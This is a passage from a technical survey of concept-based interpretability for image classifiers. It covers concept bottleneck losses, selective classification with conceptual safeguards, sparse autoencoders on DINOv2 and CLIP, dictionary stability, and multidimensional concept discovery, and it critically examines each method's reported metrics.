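Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, add two losses to the usual concept and class losses of a concept bottleneck model. Neither depends on uncertainty. The first, the immediate label loss, trains the layer that feeds the concept predictions to predict the class directly as well. The second, the concept orthogonal loss, is

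(1 − d₁) + λ|d₂|.

Here d₁ combines the cosine similarities between pairs of images with the same value for a concept, and d₂ does the same for pairs with different values.

Despite its name, this loss acts on the images' features, whereas EDDP's orthogonality loss acts on the detectors' directions. It also uses one feature vector per image for all concepts, so if two birds agree on 90 of 100 attributes, the cosine between their vectors counts 90 times towards d₁ and 10 times towards d₂. The loss therefore pulls together images that share many attributes, but it does not directly give each concept its own direction.

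On a dataset of bird species, a standard network without concepts classified 82.3% of images correctly. The model with the immediate label loss reached 83.6%, and adding the orthogonal loss raised this to 84.1%. The orthogonal loss also raised concept accuracy from 93.9% to 97.3%. Accuracy can be high without good precision, since a detector that always answers "no" is 95% accurate for an attribute found on 5% of birds. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou did not report precision, AP, coverage or redundancy.

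Some methods use uncertainty only after training, to choose which concepts a person should check. The choice also depends on how confident the person is and how much the concept affects the class prediction.

### The other meaning of coverage

In selective classification, a model can decline to make a prediction, and "coverage" means the share of inputs for which it makes one. A coverage of 0.86 therefore means that the model declines about one image in seven, whereas for concept detectors it means that about one patch in seven activates no detector.

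*Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) describes a selective classifier. The system estimates the probability of each concept, then the probability of the class, and makes a prediction only if the class probability is below a threshold τ or above 1 − τ.

Suppose a concept has a probability of 0.6, and melanoma has a probability of 0.95 if the concept is present and 0.10 if it is absent. Rounding 0.6 up to 1 would give melanoma a probability of 0.95, which is enough for a prediction with τ = 0.1. The safeguard averages over both possibilities, which gives 0.6·0.95 + 0.4·0.10 = 0.61, so it makes no prediction.

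The safeguard can also have a person confirm the concepts most likely to settle the prediction. In a test on recognising flycatchers with τ = 0.05, a model that rounded its concepts had a coverage of 26.9%, while the safeguard without human help had a coverage of zero. With a 20% budget for human checks, coverage was 46.2% for the rounding model with randomly chosen checks and 84.6% for the safeguard with targeted ones. Joren and colleagues report coverage and accuracy in this selective sense, but not the detectors' precision, AP, patch coverage or redundancy.

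## Larger dictionaries and multidimensional concepts, 2023 to 2026

EDDP and its predecessors learn at most one detector per dimension of the layer, and each detector has a single direction. Sparse autoencoders learn many more directions than the layer has dimensions, and multidimensional methods let one concept occupy several directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds a layer's embeddings from a few active units. The encoder turns an embedding x into a list of I amounts, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

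v = ReLU(W_encᵀ(x − c) + b) and x̂ = W_dec v + c.

Here c is a constant offset and b contains one number per unit, which acts as a threshold. In the basic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(v₁ + … + v_I),

where the second term pushes most of the amounts to zero. The TopK version instead keeps the K largest amounts and sets the rest to zero.

Confusingly, the SAE's encoder contains what Doumanoglou and colleagues call decoding directions, and its decoder contains the encoding directions, as they explain in an appendix. They also list how EDDP differs from an SAE. An SAE learns its encoding directions by minimising reconstruction error, while EDDP estimates them from how embeddings vary with the detectors' readings. The basic SAE penalises amounts, so 5 units of a concept add five times the penalty of 1 unit. EDDP penalises the outputs of a sigmoid, which are close to 1 for both amounts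 if both readings are well above the threshold. The basic SAE also does not use the classifier's predictions.

Dictionaries have more directions than dimensions because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Suppose three concepts share a plane, with encoding directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A patch with 2 units of the first concept has the embedding (2, 0). Its readings along the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which gives the correct amounts. If a patch has 1 unit each of the first two concepts, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both amounts are half their true value. The scheme therefore depends on few concepts being present at once.

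EDDP's ideal is for each detector to be perpendicular to the encoding directions of all other concepts. This is impossible with more than D concepts, because it requires the encoding directions to be linearly independent, and a D-dimensional space has at most D linearly independent directions. For a similar reason, the detectors' boundaries need not meet at a common point.

### Active, dead and duplicate units

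In a TopK SAE, K units are active on every patch if at least K readings are positive. If an active unit counts as firing, coverage is 1 and redundancy is K by design, so neither score measures quality. Researchers usually report R², the share of the variation in the embeddings that the reconstruction accounts for, instead. As with other reconstruction methods, R² can be high even when a rare concept is missing.

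*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE with 32,000 units trained on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and repeatedly updates each patch's embedding with information from the others. The DINOv2 layer used has 768 dimensions, so the SAE has about 42 units per dimension. With 8 active units per patch on average, it reconstructs the embeddings with an R² above 88%.

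A typical unit therefore fires on 0.025% of patches, a tenth of the rate for EDDP-C's detectors on ResNet18. At that rate, a unit can pass the IoU cut-off of 0.04 only for labels that apply to less than about 0.6% of patches. Network Dissection would therefore reject many good units in such a dictionary because they fire on so few patches.

Dead units, which never fire, increase a dictionary's size but not its coverage. They were rare in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), where only 10 of 12,288 units in one SAE for CLIP were active on fewer than 16 training images.

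The same work looked for duplicate units by comparing the 16 images that activated each unit most strongly. About 16,000 of 75.4 million pairs of units (0.02%) shared at least one image, roughly what random choices from ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would give. Only 20 pairs shared 11 or more. The SAE thus had very few duplicates, but this test cannot detect two units that respond to different pictures of the same thing.

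Such pairs can arise through splitting. Suppose poodles have the embedding (1, 0.3) and huskies (1, −0.3). A single "dog" unit with direction (1, 0) leaves a squared error of 0.09 on each patch. Two units, one per breed, leave no error, and still only one is active per patch. A larger dictionary can therefore improve reconstruction by replacing a broad unit with narrow ones. Redundancy stays the same, but the average recall for "dog" halves if the breeds are equally common.

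A Matryoshka SAE is designed to keep broad units as well. Its units are arranged in nested groups, and training requires each group, from smallest to largest, to reconstruct the embedding on its own. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* tested this on photographs of plants and animals by measuring how closely related the species that activated each unit were. On a scale where higher numbers mean closer relatives, the average was 3.33 in the first group, which had only three units, then rose from 2.92 in the second group to 4.06 in the last.

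### Monosemanticity and dictionary size

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* also introduced a monosemanticity score, which is high if a unit responds to similar images. Let aₙ be the unit's activation on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let sₙₘ be the cosine similarity of two images according to a separate model. The score is the weighted average

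Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ,

over all pairs of different images. (The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead, which would give rarely active units scores near zero and cannot produce the reported values.) In a study with 71 raters and 1,000 pairs of units, people agreed with the score in 79% of cases about which unit's images were more alike.

The table gives results for Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's last layer, with about 20 active units per image.

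| Units per dimension | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Best unit | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Worst unit | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| R² | 67% | 72% | 74% | 76% | 78% | 78% |

The average score peaks at four units per dimension, although the best unit's score and the reconstruction continue to improve beyond that. The extreme scores at 64 units per dimension are probably partly due to chance, because a typical unit would be active on only about 23 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, compared with 1,300 in the smallest SAE. If a unit is active on just two images, its score is the similarity of those two.

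CLIP's own neurons all score about 0.01, but this comparison favours the SAEs. Neurons activate at least slightly on nearly every image, so their scores are close to the average similarity of all images, whatever they respond to. An SAE sets most activations to zero, which removes most images from the average. Thresholding the neurons' activations first, as Network Dissection does, would have made the comparison fairer.

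Allowing fewer active units also raises the score but worsens reconstruction. With one active unit per image, the average score was 0.37 and R² was 31%, while with 50 they were 0.07 and 75%. These experiments used one embedding per image, so they do not show how well the units locate concepts within an image.

### Whether a second run finds the same directions

If two training runs on the same data produce different dictionaries, it is hard to know which directions reflect the network and which are due to chance. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured the agreement between two runs by pairing their directions to make the average cosine as high as possible. They call this average "stability".

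They compared SAEs with two forms of NMF that can handle embeddings with negative values. Semi-NMF allows negative entries in the directions, and convex NMF makes each direction a weighted average of real embeddings. Their method, the relaxed archetypal SAE, makes each direction a weighted average of k-means cluster centres plus a small correction. The table gives results on DINOv2 with 2,000 directions, about 200 of them active per patch. The last column gives the highest cosine similarity between any two directions in one dictionary.

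| Method | R² | Dead units | Stability | Highest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic SAE | 84% | 0% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| TopK SAE | 90% | 0% | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Semi-NMF | 67% | 6% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Convex NMF | 55% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89% | 2% | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Standard SAEs reconstruct the embeddings much better than NMF but are less stable. The archetypal SAE appears to combine both advantages. The two NMF dictionaries and the archetypal SAE each contain at least one pair of nearly identical directions. Fel and colleagues suggest that a stability near 0.5 means, as a first approximation, that half the concepts recur and half are new. But stability is an average, so it would also be near 0.5 if every direction had only a moderately similar partner.

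The archetypal SAE's stability has a simpler explanation (*Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung, 2026). Every archetypal run starts with the same cluster centres as its directions, whereas standard SAEs start from random directions. Brzozowski and Chung repeated the comparison on DINOv2 patches and added a standard SAE that started from the same cluster centres. Distance here is one minus the average cosine similarity between paired directions.

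| SAE | Distance between runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| Standard, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 |

With a shared starting point, the standard SAE was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed its inputs slightly better. In a separate test on a small language model, both kinds started from random directions. After training on 50 million words or word fragments, the distance was about 0.35 for the archetypal SAE and 0.17 for the standard one.

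The vision test used only pictures of rabbits, and the random-start test did not involve a vision model, so the archetypal constraint might help in other settings. But the original result does not show that independent runs converge on the same concepts. Agreement between UIBE runs would also be weak evidence that the data determine the directions, because each run starts from the neurons' axes.

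### Recovering known objects

Fel and colleagues tested whether a dictionary finds the right concepts, which stability and reconstruction do not show. They made collages of four objects from a known set, computed one embedding per collage, and gave each method as many directions as there were objects. For each object, they then found the unit and threshold that best predicted whether it was in a collage.

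On ResNet50, average accuracy was 76% for k-means, 82% for a TopK SAE, 83% for both PCA and semi-NMF, and 96% for the archetypal SAE. The ranking was similar on three transformers, except that the TopK SAE ranked above PCA. The accuracies below 85% are less impressive than they look because, with 9 to 20 objects per set, always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time.

The archetypal SAE clearly did better. Cluster centres alone do not explain this, since k-means was among the least accurate methods, but the test did not include a standard SAE initialised with cluster centres. The test also used only 9 to 20 directions, so it does not show what a large dictionary would recover.

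A larger dictionary does not necessarily include the directions the classifier uses. For each class, Fel and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the class's weight vector and the closest direction in the dictionary. For a TopK SAE on the convolutional network ConvNeXt, the average was 0.17 with both 512 and 32,000 directions. The archetypal SAE averaged 0.56 with 32,000.

### Concepts that fill a subspace

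A larger dictionary still describes each concept with one direction. Suppose a network instead represents cars as points on a circle of radius 1, where position shows the angle of view, and patches without cars lie near the centre. A detector with direction (1, 0) and threshold 0.87 fires on views within 30 degrees of that direction, or a sixth of the circle. Six such detectors, spaced 60 degrees apart, find all the cars without overlapping. Each has perfect precision but a recall of 1/6. All six have the same label, and S2 counts only one of them, yet removing any one would leave a sixth of the cars undetected.

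A detector for the whole plane would measure the distance from the centre and find every car by itself. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, look for such subspaces in three steps:

1. Write each patch embedding as a combination of as few other embeddings as possible.
2. Group embeddings that use one another, since they probably lie in the same subspace.
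3. Apply PCA to each group to find the directions that span its subspace.

The method then splits a new embedding into one part per subspace and a remainder. The length of each subspace's part measures how strongly its concept is present. To outline concepts in an image, the method assigns each patch to the subspace with the longest part, or to the remainder. Each patch gets at most one concept, so redundancy equals coverage, and a patch of a red car cannot count as both "car" and "red".

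MCD also measures how much of a class's weight vector w lies within the subspaces:

completeness = 1 − ‖w⊥‖²/‖w‖²,

where w⊥ is the part outside all of them. On a ResNet50, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts per class to reach a completeness of 0.5, while PCA needed 146.7 single directions. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that MCD's explanations are more concise. However, each MCD concept had 44.2 dimensions on average, for a total of about 212, so MCD used fewer concepts but more dimensions. A concept with 44 dimensions can also vary in many ways that its length does not reveal.

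When Kumar and Ahuja measured MCD's faithfulness, they left out the remainder because it has no interpretable meaning, so whatever the classifier used outside the subspaces counted as error.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) combines subspaces with large dictionaries. Its block-sparse featurizers group the directions into small blocks, treat the amounts in each block as a vector, and keep the k blocks with the longest vectors. If one block has amounts (0.6, 0.8) and another has (0.9, 0), their lengths are 1 and 0.9, so with k = 1 the method keeps the first block, even though the second contains the largest single amount.

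In a test on artificial data made from known curves and surfaces, these methods recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each concept, compared with 53% for a TopK SAE, which spread each concept over several units. The data matched the methods' assumptions, so the result mainly shows that they work when those assumptions hold. On DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, the concepts typically had two to four dimensions, far fewer than MCD's 44, perhaps because MCD divides each class into only a few broad concepts.

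### Detectors that share a label

Fel and colleagues also provide a real example of several detectors for one concept. InceptionV1, an early convolutional network, has well-known neurons that each respond to curves of a particular orientation. They found that these neurons all read from a single continuous structure, on which position corresponds to orientation, so it would be wrong to count the neurons as either duplicates or unrelated concepts.

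Something similar could explain why EDDP learns many detectors that share a label but, as Doumanoglou and colleagues report, mostly respond to different patches. Each detector might cover part of a subspace, but an arbitrary division of the concept would produce the same pattern.

The comparison with supervised detectors on ResNet18 counts against at least the simplest form of the subspace explanation. IBD's single directions had an average recall of 0.60 with high precision, which would be impossible if the concepts surrounded the centre as in the circle example. But a concept could have one direction that all its examples share and others along which they vary. One detector would then be enough to find cars, and the others could distinguish kinds of car. To test this, researchers could fit a subspace to the encoding directions of detectors with the same label and check whether moving within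 it changes the image in a consistent way.

### Evidence on vision transformers

Doumanoglou and colleagues did not test EDDP on transformers. The transformer studies above use different methods and scores, so they do not show how well EDDP would work there.

Subspace methods have had mixed results. Puścian's *Multi-dimensional concept discovery in multimodal encoders* (2026) applied MCD to SigLIP, a transformer that matches images with text. Some of the six concepts per category outlined a dog, a leash or a horse's face quite precisely. But for vehicles, the concept that contributed most to the prediction sometimes covered the rider rather than the bicycle.

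In their DINOv2 dictionary, Fel and colleagues found that many directions cluster together instead of being nearly perpendicular. They propose that concepts are regions around typical examples, so that a patch might be close to "rabbit" among animals and "brown" among colours. But their method may have caused some of the clustering. They used an archetypal SAE, which makes every direction an average of real embeddings, and in the earlier comparison on DINOv2, the directions of this kind of SAE were concentrated in far fewer dimensions than those of a TopK SAE.

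They also found units that help to classify an object but fire everywhere in the image except on the object. An "elsewhere" unit for rabbits could reliably indicate that an image contains a rabbit and still have zero precision for "rabbit", because none of the patches it fires on would show one.
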